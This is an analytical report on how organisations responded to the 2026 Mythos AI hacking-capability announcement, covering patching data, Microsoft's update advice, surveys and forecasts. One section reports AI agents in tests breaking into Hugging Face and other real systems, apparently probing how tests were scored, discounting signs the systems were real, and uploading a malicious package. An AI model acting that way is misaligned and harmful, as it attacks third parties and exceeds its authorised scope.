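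Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If the attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The test also didn't penalize the model for setting off security alerts, which a real defender might have noticed. The model failed a second test, on a simulated industrial cooling system, but it got stuck in the part that involved ordinary office computers, so its failure is little evidence of whether industrial equipment is safe.

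The most reasonable conclusion for the hospital was that weak basic defenses had become more dangerous. In May, Microsoft (2026) similarly advised organizations to put fewer systems on the internet, separate administrators' accounts from ordinary ones, and divide networks into segments so that an intruder can't easily move between them. It also considered fast detection and containment as important as fast patching. Organizations can take all of these steps without knowing which flaws Mythos Preview had found.

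The institute was unsure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, but Bain & Company, a consulting firm, told business leaders that the institute had confirmed it could not reliably do so. An executive who read only Bain's brief could have believed that researchers had tested strong defenses and that the defenses had held. Bain still urged companies to act, but its mistake would reassure executives who thought their own defenses were strong.

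### How experts received it

Within about a week, the Cloud Security Alliance, the security training provider SANS Institute and the software security nonprofit OWASP published a joint briefing. Its contributors included a former director of CISA, a former US National Cyber Director and Google's head of security. Another 70 security and technology executives edited or reviewed it. The contributors expected attackers to find and exploit flaws faster than organizations could patch them, and wrote that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

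The briefing argued that attackers can have an advantage even without better models than defenders. Both sides can use AI to find a flaw, but an attacker can use the result immediately, while a company has to test a patch and get permission to install it. The briefing recommended that organizations adopt AI for defense sooner. It also recommended rewriting their plans for handling attacks and changing internal policies so that more of the defense could run automatically.

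Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, was less confident that AI tools would solve the problem. According to CyberScoop, he wrote that AI hacking tools had succeeded largely by looking in places defenders had neglected for a decade, such as old firmware and routers whose makers no longer exist. If nobody writes patches for a router, an organization has to find it and replace it. Ellis also expected bureaucracy and long supply chains to slow the adoption of defensive AI.

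By September, the predicted flood had not appeared in zero-day attacks on Microsoft's products. Microsoft fixed 974 flaws that month, a record at the time, but only two were zero-days, meaning attackers were already using them. According to CyberScoop, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative wrote in a blog post that there had been no matching rise in active exploits "yet". However, the joint briefing was mainly about organizations installing patches too slowly, and Google's count of newly exploited flaws across all companies rose in 2026. The prediction was therefore too strong for Microsoft's zero-days, but the September figures can't show whether it was wrong about attacks on unpatched systems.

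### Attention and planning

Governments and financial institutions were reviewing the risks from Mythos within days of its announcement, according to CyberScoop. In an interview for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), Kathryn Hall of Optiv, a company that sells security services, said that "boardrooms are now listening". She also said that progress had varied a great deal between organizations.

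Jason Lewkowicz, who leads security work at the consulting firm Accenture, said that about 80% of clients at first wanted to patch faster, but that by October about 80% wanted to rethink their whole approach. His percentages are impressions, and Accenture had encouraged this change.

This shift could be a step backward on the scale of response described earlier, because a client that wants a new strategy may spend a month in workshops when it could have been fixing flaws. The strategy could still be more useful than faster patching if it leads engineers to the flaws that matter most. Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security, another service provider, said organizations had made the most progress in deciding which problems to fix first.

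Many of these clients were interested in continuous threat exposure management, in which staff keep looking for routes an attacker could take through their network instead of occasionally reviewing a list of flaws. Brickhouse said companies had already been moving toward it and Mythos sped up the move. Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros gave an example of how it changes priorities. A firewall rule may already block attacks on a flaw in a web server, while another flaw on a machine with a public internet address has no such protection. The second flaw may need attention first even if its severity score is lower.

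If the hospital adopted this approach, its engineers would map how an attacker could get from the remote-access server to patient records. They might find that one badly configured account connects the two, and fix that account before starting on a long list of internal flaws. Someone would still have to make the change, though, and the experts Alspach interviewed said that many businesses could now see their problems better but faced the same obstacles as before when they tried to fix them.

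The people interviewed all sell advice or services that become more valuable when clients worry about AI. They also hear mostly from organizations that have asked for help. The interviews are good evidence that some companies changed their plans, but they can't show how many did.

### Spending and the Chainguard survey

The broadest evidence on spending comes from the Chainguard-commissioned survey cited earlier on unpatched flaws. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Wakefield Research surveyed 1,300 security leaders, all directors or more senior, online in ten countries in September 2026. Their companies had at least 500 employees, or 250 in Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

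| Level of response | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Attention | 93% worried that their company couldn't fix flaws fast enough against AI-driven exploits |
| Spending | 51% had moved staff to fixing flaws; 40% had hired security staff; 39% had added engineers |
| Changed practices | 50% had adopted software components designed to be secure by default; 47% had reduced their dependence on outside software; 42% scanned more often |
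| Flaws fixed | No measurement; 66% at billion-dollar companies knowingly left serious flaws open at least sometimes |

A worry that 93% of leaders share can't explain why some companies patch quickly and others don't. The staffing figures are better evidence of action, but there are no figures from before April to compare them with. Many large companies hire security staff in any given year, so those that did in 2026 might have done so anyway. Chainguard also sells secure software components, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that half of the companies had adopted them.

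Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for these companies, since 70% of respondents said it was easy to get a budget for defending against AI-driven threats. However, 39% had bought tools they hadn't rolled out, and only 22% rated their tools as very effective. A company that has bought a patching tool but not installed it has reached the third level of the scale, though its servers are as vulnerable as before.

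The survey partly contradicts Hall's description of attentive boards. Although budgets were easy to get, 93% of respondents said that senior leaders should show more urgency. Both could be true if boards approve spending more readily than interruptions. The hospital's board might agree to pay for a third engineer but refuse to let the engineers shut down the remote-access server for an evening. Respondents at large companies did mostly cite disruption and competing work as their reasons for leaving flaws unfixed.

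The extra work may also be wearing out the people who do it. In the survey, 64% of leaders said AI-accelerated attacks had contributed moderately or greatly to their burnout in the past year. More than half expected that within a year AI would routinely find flaws faster than their teams could handle them. The first result is an opinion about a cause and the second is a forecast, but both are consistent with the growth in the number of patches.

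Another frequently quoted budget figure comes from Bain & Company, which wrote that most companies planned to raise security spending by about 10% a year, and that many would need to double it or more. Doubling would take a little over seven years at that rate. The 10% figure comes from Bain's 2025 survey, conducted before Mythos was announced, so it can't show how companies responded to Mythos.

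Bain also cited an average security budget of 0.69% of revenue. At that rate, a hospital with annual revenue of $200 million would spend about $1.4 million, and a 10% rise would add $138,000, perhaps enough for one more engineer. It is harder to judge whether hospitals need to spend twice as much, because Bain based that estimate on its experience with large clients and sells advice on how to spend the money.

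### Microsoft's new advice on Windows updates

Microsoft made the clearest change in rules. On April 27, 20 days after the Mythos announcement, *Protect your estate*, by a Microsoft employee writing as AriaUpdated (2026), told organizations to install Windows security updates within three days of release. Many companies had allowed 14 or 28 days. Microsoft's reporting tool would now label a device "exposed" after three days without the latest update and "critical" after seven.

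Three Windows settings determine how long an update can take. The deferral period is the time before Windows offers the update to a device. The deadline is the number of days between that offer and a forced installation. The grace period gives the user extra time before a forced restart. Windows Latest (2026) quoted Jeremy Chapman, a director at Microsoft, as recommending a deferral of less than three days, a deadline of zero or one day and a grace period of at most two days.

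Suppose the hospital used to defer updates for 14 days, with a five-day deadline and a two-day grace period. A laptop could go 21 days without an update. With no deferral, a one-day deadline and a two-day grace period, the limit would be three days. But if the hospital chose the longest settings that Chapman recommended, in whole days, the limit would be 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 days. Microsoft's tool could then label some of its laptops as exposed even though the hospital had followed the advice on each setting.

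Companies have good reasons to wait before installing updates. After the update of June 9, 2026, Microsoft Office programs sometimes froze or crashed on computers that ran software from the security company Check Point. A hospital that updated every laptop on the first day could have left doctors unable to open documents. Testing the update on 20 laptops first and updating the rest two days later would catch some such problems and still meet the three-day target.

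Microsoft has tried to make the faster schedule less disruptive. Its *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT*, from November 17, recommended "hotpatch" updates, which install some security fixes without a restart. Microsoft also offers maintenance windows, which let staff choose the hours when machines such as medical devices can be updated.

In the same post, Microsoft announced that the default deadline for security updates was now one day. A default can have more effect than advice because it also applies at companies where nobody has read the advice. It probably matters less at companies whose administrators have already chosen their own settings, which may include many of those with 14- or 28-day targets. For these companies, Microsoft added a warning that appears when someone creates or edits a slow update schedule.

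Companies can also block devices that lack required updates from connecting to their systems. Since April, Microsoft has encouraged companies to do this by combining its update rules with its access controls. This resembles the internet provider's quarantine described earlier, which got more customers to fix a problem than email did. A hospital would have to make exceptions, since a nurse may need a patient's record before their laptop has finished updating.

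It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the Mythos announcement. Microsoft gave AI-powered attacks as its reason, but as a Glasswing partner it also had direct experience of the model. It was also building MDASH, its own system for finding flaws, which combines more than 100 AI agents. In July, it warned customers that each release would contain more security fixes as a result, according to The Stack. Microsoft may therefore have changed its advice mainly because it knew how many patches were coming.

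The advice is also limited mostly to laptops and desktop computers, which were already the easiest machines to patch. The hospital could update every laptop within three days and still have an old flaw in its remote-access server.

### Were computers patched faster?

Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026), published on November 5, reported that fewer than half of the enterprise devices in a sample had installed an update two weeks after its release. If those devices are typical, most enterprise devices were still far from meeting Microsoft's three-day target more than six months after the company announced it.

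This figure alone doesn't show whether patching had become slower or whether the warnings had any effect. If only a third of the same devices had been up to date after two weeks in 2025, "fewer than half" could be an improvement.

An older figure seems to contradict it. SecurityBrief Asia's *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks* (2026) reported data from Acronis, which sells backup and security software, for small and midsize businesses in the second half of 2025. The median time to install a Microsoft patch was 7.7 days, and the slowest 10% of installations took 38.6 days. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that patching slowed after April.

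The difference could come entirely from what each company counted. A median installation time, like the median repair times discussed earlier, leaves out devices that never install the update. If 30 of a company's 100 laptops install it within 7.7 days, 15 more by the end of the second week, another 15 later and the other 40 never, the median is about 7.7 days, but 45 laptops are up to date after two weeks. Small businesses may also be more likely to let Windows update itself than large ones, which tend to test updates first.

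None of these figures isolates the effect of the Mythos announcement. A better test would follow the same devices through every monthly Windows update from late 2025 onward and record the share that had installed each update after a fixed number of days. Since Windows updates are cumulative, that share wouldn't fall just because Microsoft had found more flaws.

The April update could help separate the effect of the Mythos announcement from that of Microsoft's new advice. Microsoft released the update on April 14, a week after the announcement and 13 days before the advice. Suppose 45% of devices had installed each of the January, February and March updates within 13 days of release, and 55% had installed the April update in that time. The advice couldn't explain that rise, and the announcement would be a plausible cause.

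It still wouldn't be the only possible explanation. Windows Latest counted 169 fixes in April, compared with 81 in March, and the larger update may itself have seemed more urgent. An unchanged share in April wouldn't rule out a later effect, because large companies may need more than 13 days to change their rules.

The later months are harder to interpret because CISA issued its new directive in June and PHP2Shell put many operators on alert in October. An annual average from November 2025 to October 2026 would be even less useful, because it would combine more than five months before the announcement with almost seven months after it. Researchers with such data would need to report each month separately.

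Microsoft's new default is easier to study. The first regular monthly update since the company announced the change is due on December 8, 2026. Suppose the share of devices updated within three days rises from 20% to 40% at companies that use the default, and from 20% to 25% at companies with their own settings. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the default added about 15 percentage points. This comparison would measure the effect of a setting that Microsoft changed partly because of AI, rather than the effect of reading about AI.

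To test whether the warnings make customers update faster, Microsoft could show some customers, chosen at random, a short summary of the latest AI capability report next to their list of outdated devices. Other customers would see only the list. If both groups updated equally fast, that would suggest the summary had little effect.

### Models that entered real systems

The disclosures of July to September 2026 described attacks that AI models made on real targets without anyone intending them to. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

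Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. According to the company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected the models to the internet. The models then discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their own models.

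These cases weaken one objection to the earlier capability reports, that the models had succeeded only against simulated networks. They don't show how often a model would get into a well-defended company, because developers disclosed only incidents where a model succeeded. METR's investigation made the Hugging Face case easier to trust than the 2025 espionage report, which outsiders had little means of checking.

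The best-documented responses came from developers and public authorities. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These measures may prevent another accident during a test, but they don't fix flaws in the systems that other organizations run.

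The disclosures gave most operators little information about which of their systems to repair. In one more specific case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, a site from which programmers download ready-made components. An operator that knew the package's name and had an up-to-date list of the components in its software could check whether the package was among them. The hospital would probably have to ask the companies that write its software whether they had used the package.

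## How likely are defenders to act on the next report?

The next report on AI hacking ability will very likely lead to meetings and budget requests. By itself, it will probably get operators to fix only about three more flaws in every hundred within two weeks. They would fix many more if the warning named flaws that have patches, and more still if a legal deadline applied. The forecasts below are this report's estimates, based on past cases and judgment.

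### A model of the steps from warning to fix

A report causes a repair only if an organization gets through every step between hearing the warning and installing the patch. The chance of that is a product:

P(repair) = P(reached) × P(believed) × P(flaw found) × P(approved) × P(finished)

Each factor is the chance that an organization passes one step, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. The example covers organizations like the hospital that have a serious flaw in an internet-facing server and, without the report, wouldn't install the available patch within the next 14 days. The last column shows how the final result changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their best guesses.

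| Step | Best guess | Range | Chance of a repair across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report reaches someone responsible for security | 80% | 50–95% | 2.4–4.6% |
| That person believes it | 80% | 60–95% | 2.9–4.6% |
| Staff connect it to their own systems and find the flaw | 30% | 10–60% | 1.3–7.7% |
| Managers approve an early repair | 40% | 20–70% | 1.9–6.7% |
| Engineers finish within 14 days | 50% | 30–80% | 2.3–6.1% |

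Multiplying the best guesses gives a 3.8% chance that defenders will act on the next report. The result is 0.2% with every input at the bottom of its range and 30% with every input at the top, so the model is much more useful for identifying where warnings fail than for giving a precise number.

Some operators would have patched in time without the report. If they account for 25% of the flaws, the report raises the share fixed within 14 days from 25% to about 28%. That increase would be hard to detect in a scan, because patching speeds vary by more than this from year to year.

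Helping operators find the flaw would raise the chance of a repair most. Doubling any of the five inputs would double the result, but belief can't double because it is already at 80%. If a more dramatic test convinced every reader, the chance of a repair would rise only to 4.8%. If the warning instead identified which of the operators' machines had the flaw, and the chance of finding it rose to 90%, the chance of a repair would be 11.5%. That is close to the 11 to 13 points that emails about specific flaws added in the large international experiments, though the match is partly luck because those experiments measured repairs differently.

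The steps are not independent, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of organizations are well run and half are neglected. The well-run half have chances of 50%, 70% and 80% on the last three steps, and the neglected half have 10%, 10% and 20%. The averages are still 30%, 40% and 50%. But across all the steps, the well-run organizations make the repair 18% of the time and the neglected ones 0.1% of the time, which averages to 9%, while multiplying the averages gives 3.8%. The true figure is higher because most organizations that find the flaw are well run, so their managers are more likely than average to approve the repair.

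Dependence between the steps can also lower the overall probability. If a report persuades managers to approve dozens of repairs at once, the hospital's two engineers are less likely to finish any particular one on time.

### Four versions of the next warning

The next table gives estimates of how much would be fixed 3, 14 and 90 days after each of four warnings. For firms, the figures are percentages of affected internet-facing systems fixed, including those that operators would have fixed without a warning. For volunteer maintainers, they are percentages of affected projects that have released a fixed version. The last two warnings also name flaws that have patches.

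| Next warning | Large firms (3 / 14 / 90 days) | Small firms | Volunteer maintainers | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability report alone | 10 / 30 / 50 | 10 / 20 / 40 | 2 / 8 / 25 | Mythos Preview announcement |
| Named flaws with patches | 25 / 50 / 75 | 15 / 35 / 55 | 10 / 25 / 50 | Heartbleed and PHP2Shell |
| Binding deadline | 40 / 65 / 90 | 25 / 45 / 65 | 10 / 25 / 50 | CISA's deadlines for federal agencies |
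| Mass attack soon afterward | 45 / 70 / 85 | 30 / 50 / 65 | 20 / 40 / 60 | Attacks on cPanel in April 2026 |

Many of these estimates could be off by 15 percentage points. The differences between rows are somewhat more reliable than the numbers themselves.

**Capability report alone.** No measurement of repairs after the Mythos announcement is good enough to use directly, so the figures for firms start from ordinary patching speeds. Moody's found that half of the flaws not on CISA's list of exploited flaws disappeared from scans within 107 days. The capability report accounts for only about 3 of the 30 points at day 14. For maintainers, the row covers flaws that an AI developer reports to them privately. After more than five months, they had patched at most about half of the flaws Anthropic had reported by late May.

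**Named flaws with patches.** Operators of popular websites fixed Heartbleed much faster than this row suggests, but few flaws get that much attention. In Edwards's data, organizations outside the federal government fixed 34% of critical listed flaws within a week.

PHP2Shell helps explain the gap between large and small firms. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) writes that the PHP Foundation got patches to the biggest web hosts before releasing them publicly, but that much of the internet was still vulnerable nine days after the release. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell that it had been installed. A small clinic whose website is on a large host may have been safe before its staff heard of the flaw,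 while one that runs its own server may still be exposed, so the average for small firms combines two very different groups.

In this row and the next two, the volunteers' projects contain a component that its maintainer has already patched. The volunteers still have to add the new version to their software and release it. Log4Shell showed that this can take a long time. There is no good measurement of the delay, and these are the least certain figures in the table.

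**Binding deadline.** Federal agencies met CISA's deadlines about 15 points more often than other organizations, and the table adds the same amount for large firms that an order or contract binds to a deadline. Small suppliers would probably gain less because they have fewer engineers. The table adds nothing for volunteer maintainers because an order to operators doesn't give them more time.

In April 2026, attackers carried out a mass attack using a flaw that let them bypass the login in cPanel, a program that hosting companies use to manage customers' websites. Data from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, showed that the number of compromised machines attacking others fell from 44,000 on April 30 to 3,540 on May 3. webhosting.today (2026) attributes the 92% drop to patching by the major providers.

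The drop overstates how many operators patched, because it counts compromised machines, and an owner can clean or disconnect one without fixing the flaw on others. CISA had also given federal agencies four days to patch, as Fixed Intel reports, but that order covered few of the affected hosts. BlueKeep is the main counterexample, because news of real attacks had no visible effect on patching. In the table, an attack therefore has a large effect on patching in the first two weeks and a smaller one at 90 days, when most of the systems still unpatched belong to operators who aren't paying attention.

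### Why repairs could be faster than in the past

Automatic updates are the best reason to expect faster repairs, because they skip almost every step in the model. Abbasi argues that only automated repair, not more staff or better tools, can close the gap. Qualys sells automated repair tools, but the steady first-week figures in its data support part of the argument.

Automation works only for the software it covers. WordPress's automatic updates, for example, don't replace the PHP installation that WordPress runs on. Upgrading PHP often takes a manual step, according to the hosting company Falcon Internet, such as changing a setting in a control panel or asking the host's support staff. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (2026) found that more than 70% of the WordPress sites visible to Censys ran outdated versions of PHP, and that only 14% had the latest WordPress patch.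 The 14% figure also depends on how recently WordPress had released a patch when the sites were counted.

Changes to default settings, such as Microsoft's one-day deadline for Windows updates, could speed up patching on many laptops but on few of the internet-facing systems in the table.

AI could also help operators with repairs. *After Mythos*, a paper by Andress, Bennett and colleagues for an industry group that certifies AI agents, recommends using AI models to judge how severe a flaw is and which systems depend on the affected software. In the worked example, if such tools doubled the chance of finding the flaw to 60% and raised the chance of finishing on time to 80%, the chance of a repair would rise from 3.8% to 12%. Managers would still refuse or postpone 60% of the repairs that reached them, so AI would help much more at organizations that also changed who can approve a patch.

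Andress and colleagues polled 52 security leaders, who on average rated their own readiness against a model like Mythos at 4 out of 10 and expected it to reach 6.7 a year later. That expectation is weak evidence for a forecast, because the respondents were predicting the success of programs they run themselves. The paper also describes leading organizations that require browser updates within two days and operating system updates within five.

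Patch counts also leave out mitigations, which may make up much of the response. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec advises organizations to measure their time to mitigate instead of their time to patch (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). He recommends steps that work before anyone knows about a particular flaw, such as letting computers run only approved programs and giving each account only the access it needs.

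His argument depends on how fast attackers move. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, not counting flaws that nobody exploited (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that O'Brien cited, estimates that the average time to exploit fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026 and will be one minute in 2027. The 2027 figure is hard to believe as an average, because it would require a 1,440-fold fall in a year, after a sevenfold fall the year before. Mitigation would still be valuable if the average were only a few hours, because few organizations can test and install a patch that quickly.

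Mitigations can fail too. Deniz notes that during the PHP2Shell emergency, Cloudflare was confident enough in its filtering rules to hold a public contest to bypass them, and someone succeeded. PHP's maintainers also recommended changing a setting but warned that this was not a complete fix. Stopping an attacker who is already inside often depends on people. Symantec found that when AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, detection took 19 minutes, but the response began 19 hours later and containment took another nine hours.

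### Why repairs could be slower

Pessimists usually point to the rising number of reported vulnerabilities. In June 2026 FIRST, an international association of security response teams, revised its forecast for the year to about 66,000 new CVE numbers, after the count had run more than 46% above its original forecast (APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026)). By mid-November the total had already reached about 95,000, according to Goettl.

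The CVE count exaggerates the extra danger. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributes almost all of the early excess to two organizations, GitHub and VulnCheck, that had begun assigning many more CVE numbers, but by its own figures they account for about two-thirds (4,300 of 6,420 extra CVEs). Some of these flaws might previously have gone without a number. Trend Micro (2026) also found that the share of flaws rated critical had roughly halved.

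FIRST's *Vulnerability Forecast Update* advised software maintainers to prepare for twice as much work, but expected the work of patching live systems to stay steady through the end of 2026 because updates would contain more fixes but come out as often as before. That is probably right for the hospital's laptops, but it fits PHP less well, given the two rounds of critical fixes in October and November. The added volume should therefore slow volunteer maintainers most, followed by operators who patch many products separately.

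Defenders cannot respond to a warning by patching if their software no longer gets updates. In March 2026 Shadowserver counted more than 511,000 internet-facing Microsoft web servers running versions that no longer receive normal security updates (VPNCentral's *Over 511,000 outdated Microsoft IIS servers are still online* (2026)). Many were too old even for Microsoft's extended support. An AI model that finds flaws in this old code makes the servers easier to attack, and their operators have no patch to install. They have to replace the software, which may mean rewriting the applications that run on it.

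Fear of outages affects whether managers approve updates. Large companies already name disruption as their main reason for leaving flaws unfixed. A single bad update could make managers more cautious for months, particularly if they had agreed to skip testing because of a warning about AI.

Repeated warnings may have a similar effect. Four days after PHP's November fixes came out, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that could let attackers run code on a server. By December, commentators were asking whether the industry had overreacted in October (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). If the hospital had closed its appointment website for a day in October and then learned of no confirmed break-ins anywhere, its director could reasonably ask for more evidence before closing it again.

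The quiet outcome doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Whittaker thinks the early patches for large hosts prevented many break-ins, and that defenders were lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits later built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers (SC Media UK). But when a response succeeds, people tend to see only that nothing happened, and they may trust the next warning less.

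Automation and old equipment mostly affect different machines, so repairs could become both faster and less complete. Laptops and websites at large hosts would be repaired within days, while neglected servers would remain vulnerable for years. In that case, the table's 3-day estimates would be too low and its 90-day estimates too high.

### Predictions that public data can settle

The probabilities in this table are also this report's own.

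| Date | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2027 | Anthropic's dashboard shows that maintainers have patched less than 20% of reported flaws | 75% |
| April 21, 2027 | At least half of the PHP services on Censys' tracker with a known version still run an affected one | 80% |
| About May 2027 | Verizon reports that organizations fully fixed between 20% and 35% of their flaws on CISA's list | 80% |
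| About May 2027 | Verizon reports a median time to a full fix of between 35 and 55 days | 75% |
| June 30, 2027 | More than 51,018 new CVE numbers have come out since January 1 | 90% |

The Anthropic prediction assumes the recent pace will continue. If maintainers keep releasing about 3.1 patches a day after November 2 and the number of reported flaws keeps growing by 21 a day, they will have patched about 1,090 of 8,220 flaws by the end of March, or 13%. If they double their pace, the share will be 19%. The prediction could be wrong even if maintainers don't improve, because Anthropic may send far fewer reports or remove more duplicates.

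The PHP prediction is for a date six months after the October patch. Censys may still count old versions as affected even if they have been patched by hand, which would make the prediction somewhat more likely to come true than the real danger justifies.

The CVE threshold is FIRST's February 2026 median forecast for all of 2027, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*. At the average pace of 2026, the first six months of 2027 would produce about 55,000 CVEs. FIRST's forecast for 2025 missed by only 7.5%, but even a method with a good record can fail when AI changes how fast people find flaws. This prediction tests only the workload operators will face, not how they will respond to it.

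Verizon published its latest report on May 19, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. If it keeps the same schedule and annual window, the 2027 edition will be its first to cover months after April 2026, although about five of the 12 months will precede the Mythos announcement. The starting points are 26% fully fixed and a median of 43 days. A fully fixed share above 38%, the level of two editions ago, would be good evidence that organizations had become more thorough, but CISA's new directive and Microsoft's advice could have contributed as much as the reports on AI. A share below 20% would mean organizations had fallen further behind, even if the warnings had made them work harder.
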